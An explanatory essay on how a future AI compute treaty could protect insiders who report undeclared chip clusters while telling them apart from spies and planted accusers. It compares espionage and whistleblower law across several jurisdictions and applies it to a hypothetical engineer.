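# Telling treaty whistleblowers apart from spies and planted accusers in AI agreements

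## Why an AI treaty would need insiders to report, and what could go wrong

An AI treaty would limit what states and the companies in their territory may build, for instance by capping the computation used to train a model. No such treaty is in force. If governments ever agree to one, each will want to know whether the others are complying, and some of the evidence will have to come from people who work in AI laboratories and data centres. A treaty whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who reports a suspected breach of an international agreement to a body entitled to receive the report.

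Governments have reasons to distrust insiders who report treaty violations. A whistleblower, like a spy, gives outsiders information that a state regards as secret. A rival government could also make up a violation and feed the story into the reporting system through a false witness or an anonymous message. Any protection for honest reporters therefore needs a way to tell them apart from spies and planted accusers without frightening the honest ones into silence.

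### How states check on one another

Arms control usually starts with a declaration, a state's formal statement of its relevant facilities and activities under a treaty. The state sends it to a treaty body, an international organisation that the treaty creates to receive declarations and reports and arrange inspections. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. States also watch each other directly with satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, which treaties call national technical means. Under the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's systems for doing this. If any of this raises suspicion, a party may be able to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site, as members of the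 Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to do.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies this machinery to AI. It is the fullest draft so far, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligent AI. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require states to report runs above 10^22 before they begin. Nobody can count operations from outside a building, so most of the checks would be of the chips. The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Any cluster of more than 16 units (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would give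 the treaty body a register of the location, type and quantity of the chips in those clusters.

A cheating state would leave a site off the register, and the chance that outsiders would notice depends heavily on the site's size. Scher and colleagues consider sites of 100,000 chips easy to find because of their footprint and power draw, and think intelligence services can probably locate sites of around 10,000. They say it is unclear whether sites of 1,000 chips could be found, and expect finding sites below 100 to be quite difficult. These are the judgements of people who want the treaty to be feasible, and they cite no test in which anyone tried to find a deliberately hidden site.

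Secret research would be even harder to detect. The draft also restricts work on better training algorithms, since a more efficient algorithm achieves the same capability with fewer chips. According to the draft, a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large effort, but a few researchers working on a different approach to machine intelligence might need only ordinary hardware. Satellite photographs would not reveal their work. The draft adds that some places, such as military facilities, may be completely closed to a rival's intelligence gathering.

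### One undeclared hall

In a hypothetical case, an engineer works at a site that her government treats as secret. Her country has joined a treaty similar to this draft. In one hall she sees racks holding 4,000 H100-equivalents, and she learns that her government has not declared the hall. She reports it to the treaty body.

The hall holds 4,000 chips, 250 times the draft's limit for unmonitored chips. They would have cost roughly $125 million in 2025 prices, a sum that a state could hide much more easily than a company could. The hall is also smaller than the size that intelligence services can probably find, but larger than the size at which the draft treats detection as uncertain.

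The hall's speed matters as much. The draft rates one H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, so 4,000 of them perform about 4 × 10^18 per second and would reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 operations in 2.9 days. Real training doesn't use a chip's full capacity, but even at a quarter of the rated speed the hall would pass the threshold in under twelve days. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, which the hall could match in roughly nine days at full speed. An outside observer who reviewed satellite pictures monthly might not notice the site until a run had finished.

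The engineer may not know what the machines compute, and under the draft she would not need to, because an undeclared cluster of that size is a breach whether or not anyone trains a model on it.

### The people a secret project needs

The case for relying on insiders is that large projects are hard to carry out with few people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from the research organisation RAND, sets out six layers of checks on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, taps on the data that passes between them, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three are personnel-based: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. According to the paper, each layer could verify compliance on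 its own if fully built.

Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on a list of open problems, whereas whistleblower programmes need no new technology and have precedents. The personnel layers would also protect the technical ones. A state that wanted to defeat a chip's security features would need people to find or design a flaw, tamper with the hardware or alter the design at the factory, and any of them could reveal it.

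The paper treats satellite images and inspections as supplements. Inspectors need other evidence to know where to go, and a state might build underground, under water or inside what looks like another kind of building. It might also spread the training over many small clusters. The paper's best argument for relying on insiders is that each of these tricks tends to cost more and involve more accomplices, which creates more potential whistleblowers.

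Baker and colleagues gauged how many insiders a large AI project might have by counting the contributors whom developers named for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (not counting Microsoft's staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres, such as the engineer in the invented case. But these companies publish papers and credit their staff generously, and a secret programme would choose its staff differently. Baker and colleagues concede that a violator could confine the work to a small group of well-vetted people and keep them under surveillance. They rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear because it depends on how many people know about the work and how loyal they are.

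A reporting scheme has a fair chance of working in a commercial laboratory where staff change jobs, talk to colleagues elsewhere and can hire a lawyer. In a closed state project, the same scheme could produce no reports for years, and nobody could tell from this whether the project was complying with the treaty. The engineer's hall is more like the closed project, so her report would be valuable but hard to obtain. Automation may make reporting harder in more projects. Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer potential witnesses, though they think that managers, builders and human overseers could remain.

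### What governments have agreed so far

Neither of the main AI arrangements of autumn 2026 would give the engineer anywhere to report. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. It is a voluntary, single-page document, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The internal teams and auditors report to that committee, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The four commitments include no channel for complaints from individual employees.

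The reports also don't have to leave the company. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary on the US–China talks, Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord doesn't require notifying regulators or set any deadlines, and that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Some states have passed such laws. A new federal coordinating group, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, but it has no regulatory powers of its own.

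The September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. Both governments did announce regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for incidents, in near-identical texts that ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted side by side. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said each country would use the channel to promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The channel is therefore for accidents that governments choose to disclose, not for a data hall that one of them is hiding.

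A treaty does not look likely soon. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination on AI safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, both agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither the accord nor the dialogue limits computing power or calls for a register of chips, so insiders have no international breach to report yet.

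### The whistleblower clause in the draft

Scher and colleagues set out a detailed scheme. The second paragraph of its Article X protects "Covered Whistleblowers", people who "in good faith" give "credible information" about actual, attempted or planned violations, or about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Reports of concealed chips, undeclared data centres and falsified declarations all qualify. The clause covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information. It also protects family members and close associates if they help or if the disclosure puts them at risk.

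A covered person may take the information to the treaty body or to "a Party", meaning any member state. Under this wording, the engineer could take her account of the hall to another member state's embassy and still be a whistleblower.

The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, blacklisting, loss of benefits, visa cancellation, violence, criminal actions and imprisonment, and the paragraph makes no exception for laws on state secrets. Non-disclosure agreements would have no force against a protected report. Mistreating a whistleblower would breach the treaty, and the Executive Council, the draft's governing organ, could respond with extra monitoring or a call for sanctions. But the Council would start with the United States and China as its only members and act by consensus, so it seems either could block a response to its own conduct.

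The treaty body would run secure, confidential reporting channels, with anonymity as an option, and states would set up domestic channels that connect to them. Officials could reveal a reporter's identity only when strictly necessary. Member states would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents, and help with secure transit. The web version of the text, *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, has the same protections but gives the treaty body a different name.

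These provisions address a gap that Scher and colleagues point out: nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection system protects an informant whose own government retaliates. But one precedent they cite for asylum comes from intelligence work. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year, with their families, in the interest of national security or the intelligence mission. They also consider paying whistleblowers, which the clause leaves out, and acknowledge that people might see this as paying citizens to defect.

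Protection depends mainly on two phrases, "good faith" and "credible information", and the draft explains neither. Its article on definitions covers twenty terms, including "training run" and "AI chips", but omits both. "Good faith" concerns the reporter's state of mind and "credible information" the quality of what she brings, so a report can meet one condition without meeting the other. If the engineer counts the racks honestly but mistakes ordinary servers for AI chips, she has acted in good faith, but the draft gives no test for whether her information was credible. The draft also makes "credible information" the condition for a challenge inspection, so the same undefined phrase governs both whether a person deserves protection and whether foreign inspectors may enter a site. The paragraph provides no penalty for a knowingly false report.

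### A spy, or a planted story

Her government will most likely suspect that she is a spy. A foreign intelligence service may have recruited her long before she saw the hall, and may have told her what to photograph and whom to ask, which intelligence officers call tasking. The treaty would then give her a respectable reason to hand over secrets, and asylum afterward. The draft adds to the suspicion because it lets her report to a foreign state and requires the treaty body to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing. Governments already face the risk of spies around AI hardware. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed among the frictions before the November meeting the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

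The engineer's report could also be false. A rival could invent the hall to get inspectors into a military site, embarrass the accused government or waste the treaty body's time. The engineer could be the rival's agent, or she could be honest but have been given forged documents. Anonymous channels make this kind of deception easier, because the treaty body cannot question someone it cannot identify. Even a simple story about 4,000 chips would be plausible, because satellites could not quickly confirm or rule out a site that small.

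Checking whether the engineer is a spy is different from checking whether her accusation was planted. Proof that the hall exists doesn't clear her of spying, because a spy's report may be accurate, but finding the building empty would disprove a planted accusation. A government can also raise either suspicion in bad faith, and a state that really is hiding 4,000 chips has a strong motive to call her a spy and her report a fabrication. If it then jails her, the other engineers at the site may keep quiet, whether or not the charge was true. Lawyers call this silence of honest people a chilling effect, and in a project with only a few dozen witnesses, one well-publicised arrest might be enough to produce it.

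## How the law defines espionage and protected reporting

If the engineer's government arrests her, two sets of rules will apply. Criminal codes punish espionage, which generally means secretly obtaining or passing on protected information for a foreign power, though the exact elements differ by country. Other laws define a protected report, a disclosure for which the law forbids punishment or retaliation. Legislators wrote most espionage offences with enemy agents in mind, and most reporting rules for employees who expose fraud, pollution or corruption. An engineer who tells an international inspectorate about her own government's secret data hall is not much like either group.

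### What makes an act espionage

Espionage laws consider up to five elements: how the person obtained the information, what the information was, who received it, what the person intended, and what harm or advantage followed. Under a narrow definition prosecutors must prove most of these, while under a broad one they need only two or three.

The law of war defines spying narrowly. Under Article 29 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which govern war on land, a person is a spy only if he acts clandestinely or on false pretences, obtains or tries to obtain information in a belligerent's zone of operations, and intends to pass it to the hostile party. A soldier who scouts in his own uniform is not a spy. The engineer is not one either, because she works under her own name in peacetime and reports to a body that is not a hostile party. But Article 29 only governs how armies treat the people they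 capture. In peacetime each state applies its own criminal law, and modern criminal laws have dropped most of Article 29's limits.

The main American offences come from the Espionage Act of 1917. Section 793 of the federal criminal code applies even to someone who obtained national defence information lawfully, if they have reason to believe it could injure the United States or help any foreign nation and wilfully give it to someone "not entitled to receive it". The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Section 794 covers delivery to a foreign government or its people and carries up to life imprisonment, or death in some cases.

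The Supreme Court explained the key terms in Gorin v. United States (1941). Mihail Gorin, a Soviet citizen acting for his government, had paid a civilian investigator in US naval intelligence for the contents of more than fifty reports, mostly about Japanese activities in America. He argued that the phrase "national defense" was too vague to define a crime. The Court read the phrase broadly, to include "related activities of national preparedness", but held that the law was not too vague because its intent requirement limited the offence to people who act in bad faith. Prosecutors did not have to prove injury to the United States, because an advantage to any foreign nation, friend or enemy, was enough.

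In Gorin, "bad faith" means little more than the "intent or reason to believe" that the statute already requires, so it gives honest whistleblowers little extra protection. The engineer would know that other governments will learn of the hall, because that is the purpose of her report, and a rival plainly gains from learning of it. The Act also has no public-interest defence. An American in her position would probably satisfy every other part of section 793, leaving open only whether the treaty body was entitled to receive what she gave it.

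### Whether a treaty body is a forbidden recipient

Under American law, a treaty body can be entitled to receive secret information. US officials have shared secret intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency when their government authorised it. An employee acting alone lacks that authorisation, and signing a treaty might not provide it. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty that is not self-executing has no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry it out. A whistleblower clause like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft might therefore bind the United States internationally but still leave an American engineer open to prosecution at home.

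Section 794 is harder to apply to her because the criminal code's general definition of a foreign government covers governments, factions and insurgent bodies, and does not mention international organisations. But the section also covers direct or indirect delivery to a foreign government's representatives, employees and citizens. A prosecutor could build a case on the foreign citizenship of an inspector from Vienna, or on the draft's provision that the treaty body would forward every report to Beijing as well as Washington.

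Who receives the information matters more in Britain. Under section 1 of the National Security Act 2023, a person commits an offence if they obtain or disclose protected information for a purpose they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, and they also meet the "foreign power condition". The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A person meets the condition by intending to benefit a foreign power, or by acting for or on behalf of one when they know or ought to know that they are doing so. Acting on a foreign power's behalf includes acting at its instigation, under its direction, with its financial or other help, or in collaboration with it.

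The Act defines a foreign power as a foreign head of state, government or government agency, an authority that runs a foreign territory, or a governing political party. It does not list international organisations. A British engineer who went to the treaty body on her own initiative would therefore have a good argument that she fell outside section 1, although prosecutors could still claim that she intended to benefit the rival states that would read her report. Her argument would be much weaker if she took the story to another member state's embassy, as the draft allows. An embassy is part of a foreign government, and if she went back to photograph the racks because an official there asked her to, she would be acting at its instigation.

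Even the safer route would not remove all her legal risk, because the Official Secrets Act 1989 has no foreign power condition. Under the Act, officials and government contractors who make damaging disclosures about defence or international relations without authority face up to two years in prison. In R v Shayler (2002), the House of Lords held that a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper could not argue in his defence that publication was in the public interest.

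China's Counter-Espionage Law, in the version in force since July 2023, covers a much wider set of recipients, because the foreign party does not have to be an intelligence service. Under it, espionage includes stealing, buying or unlawfully supplying state secrets when a foreign institution, organisation or individual does this, instigates it or pays for it, or when someone in China colludes with them. The 2023 revision also extended the protected material beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data and items that concern national security or national interests. Article 111 of the Criminal Law separately punishes anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation, even without collusion, normally with five to ten years in prison.

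A treaty body headquartered abroad is a foreign organisation on any ordinary reading. The engineer's best argument in a Chinese court would be that she had not acted "unlawfully", since her report might be lawful if China had joined a treaty that entitled its citizens to report. Nothing in the text guarantees that a court would accept this argument, and the agencies that decide what is secret would belong to the government she had accused.

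Article 275 of Russia's Criminal Code explicitly defines treason to include giving a state secret to a foreign state, "an international or foreign organisation" or their representatives, if the person learned the secret through work, study or service. Parliament added international organisations in November 2012, and the maximum sentence has been life since 2023. The article also punishes financial, technical, consultative or other assistance to such an organisation in activity against Russia's security. The most natural reading is that only the assistance offence requires a hostile purpose, so a Russian prosecutor could charge the engineer for the disclosure alone. Even before the 2012 amendment, prosecutors had brought treason charges against a former naval officer, Alexander Nikitin, and a military journalist, Grigory Pasko, over disclosures about nuclear waste.

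Britain is the only one of these four countries whose main espionage offence gives a treaty whistleblower a reasonable chance of arguing that she reported to a permitted recipient. A treaty with strong protections would therefore need each member to change its criminal law before the first report arrives.

### Ding: a theft without a foreign government

American prosecutors have another law for commercial secrets, and its first case involving AI technology depended on who was meant to benefit. Section 1831 makes it a crime to take, copy or pass on a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or an organisation or agent under its control. Section 1832 covers ordinary trade-secret theft, which doesn't have to benefit a foreign state.

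Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. From May 2022 to spring 2023 he copied files from Google's network to his personal cloud account. The files included more than two thousand pages on Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and its custom network cards, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. While still at Google he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage under section 1831 and seven of theft under section 1832.

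Ding had tried to have the espionage charges dismissed before trial, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had not disclosed anything to one. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He held that Section 1831 requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that the benefit to the foreign government can be reputational, strategic or tactical. He found that an internal memo about marketing the company's services to public universities and city governments was enough evidence for the charges to proceed, but he called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than use an opportunity it offered him.

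On 20 August 2026 Judge Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions but left his theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Timing was a large part of the reason. Prosecutors had to show that when Ding took the files, between May 2022 and April 2023, he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to the order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Their most striking evidence was from late 2023, when Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's view that by this time Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese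 government". The trial evidence did not link any of Ding's colleagues in China to the government.

The difference greatly affected Ding's punishment. Each espionage count carried up to fifteen years, but on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to twelve months minus one day, which he considered an increase over the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

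Prosecutors have won under section 1831 when they could show a state beneficiary. In 2020 a judge in San Jose convicted Hao Zhang of economic espionage for stealing trade secrets from two American companies to benefit an instrumentality of the Chinese government, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Convicted Of Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, and Conspiracy*. An instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government controls, in this case a state university. A private start-up in China didn't qualify in the same way.

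Ding never claimed to be reporting anything, so his case bears only on the espionage side of the comparison, but one of the two rulings would help the engineer and the other would hurt. A treaty body that answers to many governments is hard to describe as the instrument of one of them. But if benefit can be strategic, a report that exposes a hidden data hall to a rival might count as a benefit even if nobody makes money from it, and a person who copies documents in order to report them has the relevant knowledge when copying them. The two sides would also dispute whether a count of racks is a trade secret at all.

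American law gives trade-secret whistleblowers one clear protection. Since 2016, section 1833 has granted immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to an international organisation. An American who found an undeclared hall in a company's data centre would therefore have more legal cover if she told the Commerce Department or her own lawyer than if she told a treaty inspector.

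### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

An arrest at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the same suspicion, with much less evidence about the recipient. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, is accused of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Staff found it on 30 September behind a television, plugged into a USB port and wrapped in toilet paper, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin in January, but the defence plans to seek a delay.

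The charge concerns only how the defendant obtained information. Prosecutors need not prove that the conversations were secret, that he meant to pass them on, or that any government wanted them. The complaint does not state the purpose of the recordings.

Much of the argument over bail has nevertheless been about Saudi Arabia. Metz and Mekelburg reported in October, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, that the government called Alfozan a danger to national security. Prosecutors described frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for an AI project, and the Saudi consulate offered to cover his full bond. When police arrested him, he had one-way tickets to fly to Saudi Arabia three days later with his wife and baby. His lawyers said he was making the trip because his wife's permission to stay in the country was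 ending and he was about to start parental leave.

In November prosecutors said in a filing that they had found hundreds of audio files on the former OpenAI engineer's devices, including dozens from OpenAI meetings, and a photograph of a confidential term sheet. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reported their claim that he had sorted the recordings by date and content while in frequent touch with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyer denied that he had any special or covert ties to that government. Days before the filing, prosecutors had told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking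 about right now," according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

Prosecutors asked the court the next day to put him back in custody, and a hearing was due on 3 December. The press uses "spy" loosely, as in the headline of KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), about a man whose only charge is eavesdropping. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, has cited the case as an example of how far people will go to overtake America's lead in AI but, as Asianet Newsable noted, did not call it state-sponsored.

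Foreign contacts are weak evidence of espionage in a field where people often change countries and employers. Many engineers who might report a treaty breach will have relatives or job offers abroad, or scholarships from their home government. Tasking would be stronger evidence, but the public filings against Alfozan do not allege any.

The engineer could also commit the American offence he was charged with by leaving a recorder in a meeting room, even if she did it to prove that her managers knew about the hall. She would break no interception law by counting the racks she walks past every day.

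### The Strasbourg criteria

The most developed test for protected reporting comes from the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind 46 European states. It rests on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to impart information "regardless of frontiers" but allows restrictions for national security and to protect confidences. The leading case is Guja v. Moldova (2008). Iacob Guja ran the press office of Moldova's Prosecutor General and lost his job after he gave a newspaper letters he saw as political pressure to drop a case against police officers. The Court ruled in his favour and set out the test's six criteria.

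- Whether the person had another channel, such as a superior or a competent authority, before going outside.
- Whether the public had an interest in the information.
- Whether the information was authentic.
- How much damage the disclosure did to the employer, weighed against the public interest.
- Whether the person acted in good faith.
- How severe the punishment was, including its effect on others who might speak up.

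In Halet v. Luxembourg (2023) the Court's Grand Chamber refined the list. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC, had given a journalist sixteen documents, mostly the tax returns of multinational companies, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The companies' tax arrangements were not illegal. The Grand Chamber ruled by twelve votes to five that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression. It held that disclosing lawful conduct can serve the public interest if the conduct is reprehensible or causes serious public debate, and that courts must weigh all the harm a disclosure does, including harm to clients and other third parties as well as the employer. The Court still prefers internal reporting, but a person may report outside the organization at once if the internal channel is unreliable, if retaliation is likely, or if the information concerns the core of what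 the employer does.

Several of these criteria favour the engineer. Her own managers run the undeclared hall, so an internal complaint would go to the people hiding it. A government's secret breach of a treaty on dangerous technology is a matter of public interest under any reading of Halet. Her report would also do less harm than it might seem, because it would reveal the location, type and number of the chips, which her state had promised to put in the register. If she also handed over model designs, staff names or the layout of the site's defences, the balance would shift against her.

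A whistleblower can win at the European Court of Human Rights even if the information disclosed was secret. In Bucur and Toma v. Romania (2013), the Court applied the Guja criteria to Constantin Bucur, a member of the Romanian intelligence service who revealed what he believed was illegal telephone tapping. It held that his criminal conviction had violated Article 10. But Bucur spoke at a press conference in his own country, and Guja and Halet went to journalists. A report to a foreign inspectorate would be a harder case, because a government can more easily portray it as help to a rival.

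The Court also acts only after a state has punished someone, often years later. Guja won his case, but even after Moldova's Supreme Court ordered his reinstatement, his office asked him to resign, according to the HKS Student Policy Review's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law*. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the Convention, and Russia ceased to be a party in 2022, so the Strasbourg criteria do not bind the countries whose compliance would matter most to an AI treaty.

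### Other rules on who deserves protection

The Tshwane Principles (in full, the Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information) fit someone who works with state secrets more closely. Twenty-two organisations drafted them with more than 500 experts and published them in 2013. They are not binding on governments. Under Principle 38, public employees and contractors should be protected for disclosing information, classified or not, if they had reasonable grounds to believe it tended to show wrongdoing. They do not need supporting evidence, and their motive is irrelevant unless the report is proven to be knowingly untrue.

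Principle 37 lists the wrongdoing that qualifies, including crimes, violations of human rights and of the law of war, corruption, dangers to public health and safety, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. Breaking an arms-control treaty is not on the list. The engineer would have to argue that the undeclared hall endangered public safety. That danger is the premise of an AI treaty, but her government would dispute it. The Principles also call for her to report first to an internal office or an independent oversight body of her own state. If those fail, or if she has good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, she may go public, as long as she reveals only what is necessary. The Principles do not describe a treaty body as a recipient, so to protect a report to one, a sympathetic court would have to reason that telling a confidential inspectorate is a smaller step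 than telling the press.

The UN Convention against Corruption is binding and has 191 parties, according to HKS Student Policy Review, but it offers much less. Article 33 requires each state only to "consider" protecting people who report corruption offences "in good faith and on reasonable grounds" to the competent authorities, so a state that considers this and does nothing has arguably complied. The Review also reports that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime has found that 70 per cent of the parties lack adequate protection in national law. Article 33 would help the engineer only if she could show, for example, that someone had bribed an official to keep the hall off the register.

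The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has legal force and sets more precise conditions. Article 6 protects a person who had reasonable grounds to believe, when she reported, that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. She must also have used an internal channel, a designated national authority or EU institution, or, in limited circumstances, public disclosure. According to the recitals, her motives are irrelevant. Article 21 also shields her from liability for how she acquired the information, unless acquiring it was a crime in its own right, as using a hidden microphone could be.

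The Directive would still give her little protection. It covers breaches of listed areas of EU law, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act, but it would not cover an international treaty on computing power unless the EU made the treaty part of EU law. A treaty body is neither a national authority nor an EU institution. Most importantly, Article 3 leaves national security to the member states and preserves EU and national rules on classified information. A government could put reports about the hall outside the Directive's protection by classifying it, and a government hiding a hall would almost certainly do so.

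American law on federal employees makes a similar distinction based on who receives the disclosure. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of serious wrongdoing whatever the employee's intent, but classified information may go only to cleared domestic recipients, such as those in Congress, according to HKS Student Policy Review. Each of these systems allows people to disclose some secrets to some officials, nearly always those of their own country.

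### Good faith, reasonable belief and truth

The rules on reporting use three standards that are easy to confuse. Good faith is about why a person reports. Reasonable belief is about whether she had good grounds, at the time, to think the report was true. Truth is about whether the report is accurate, regardless of what she believed.

In Gawlik v. Liechtenstein (2021), the European Court of Human Rights treated good faith and verification as separate requirements. Lothar Gawlik, a deputy chief physician in Liechtenstein, found electronic records suggesting that a colleague had ended patients' lives with morphine, and reported him to prosecutors. The paper files, which Gawlik had not checked, would have shown that the suspicion was unfounded. The hospital dismissed him. The Court accepted that he had acted in good faith but ruled against him because an accusation that grave required him to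 verify it as far as he could. In Halet, the Court added that a person who has taken that care doesn't lose protection merely because the information later turns out to be wrong.

If the engineer made an honest mistake about the servers because she only glanced through a door, when labels on the racks would have corrected her, she has good faith without reasonable belief and could lose, as Gawlik did. If a rival's agent slipped a forged inventory into files she had every reason to trust, her report would be false but her belief reasonable, and she would deserve protection even though the accusation was planted. If she resented a missed promotion and reported a hall that really exists, her resentment would not matter under the EU Directive or the Tshwane Principles, but the Strasbourg court would ask whether personal grievance or the hope of gain had driven her. Only a report she knew was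 false when she made it fails under all of these rules, and many laws punish such reports.

A rule that ignores motive cannot separate a treaty whistleblower from a spy whose information is accurate. If a foreign intelligence service sent someone into the site and she found a real undeclared hall, her report would be true and she would have reasonable grounds to believe it. Nothing in Article 6 of the Directive excludes her. A good-faith rule could exclude her, but it would give the accused government a reason to search the reporter's life for a grudge, a debt or relatives abroad.

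The more defensible rule disregards ordinary motives and treats whether a foreign state directed the reporter as a separate question. A court would protect the report if the reporter had reasonable belief, and prosecutors who suspected espionage would have to prove that she took instructions or payment, or collected more than the report needed. The British foreign power condition partly fits this rule because most of its examples describe a relationship with a foreign state, but its alternative test, an intention to benefit one, would have to be dropped. A foreign service could still recruit someone without leaving evidence, and that person would remain protected for the report itself.

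The table applies both sets of elements to the engineer described earlier, who saw the racks in the course of her work, took no documents, and went to the treaty body on her own initiative.

| Element | How the rules treat it | The engineer's position | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage: how she obtained the information | Hague Regulations require stealth or false pretences; American, British and Russian offences also cover information held lawfully | Ordinary access through her job, which is no defence under the national laws | A hidden recorder or a break-in, which could be a separate crime |
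| Espionage: what the information was | National defence information (US), protected information (UK), state secrets or security-related data (China), state secrets (Russia) | Probably covered everywhere, because the site is secret | A public declaration of the hall |
| Espionage: who received it | Anyone not entitled (US, section 793), a foreign power (UK), any foreign organisation (China), an international organisation (Russia) | Covered in China and Russia, and in the US unless the law entitles the treaty body; arguably not covered by the UK's 2023 Act | A report to a rival's embassy, which is riskier under all four |
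| Espionage: what she intended | Reason to believe it could help a foreign nation (US); a purpose she knows or should know is prejudicial (UK); no clear hostile aim needed for disclosure (Russia) | She knows that rival states will learn of the hall, which may be enough in the US | Tasking or payment, which would strengthen the case greatly |
| Espionage: harm or advantage | Usually no proof of actual harm needed | Other states learn of a breach | Disclosure of designs or site defences, which would add real harm |
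| Protection: channel | Internal or national channels first, with exceptions (Strasbourg, Tshwane); designated authorities (EU) | Strong excuse for going outside; the treaty body is not a listed recipient in Tshwane or the EU Directive | A national law that names the treaty body |
| Protection: subject | Public interest (Strasbourg); listed wrongdoing (Tshwane); breaches of EU law (EU); corruption (UN Convention) | Strong in Strasbourg, arguable under Tshwane, weak under the other two | Evidence of bribery, or an EU law that adopts the treaty |
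| Protection: grounds | Careful checking (Strasbourg); reasonable grounds (Tshwane, EU, UN Convention) | Good, if she counted the racks and confirmed that the hall was undeclared | A glance and a guess |
| Protection: motive | Relevant in Strasbourg and the UN Convention; irrelevant under Tshwane and the EU Directive | No sign of payment or grievance | Proof that she invented the story, which defeats every claim |
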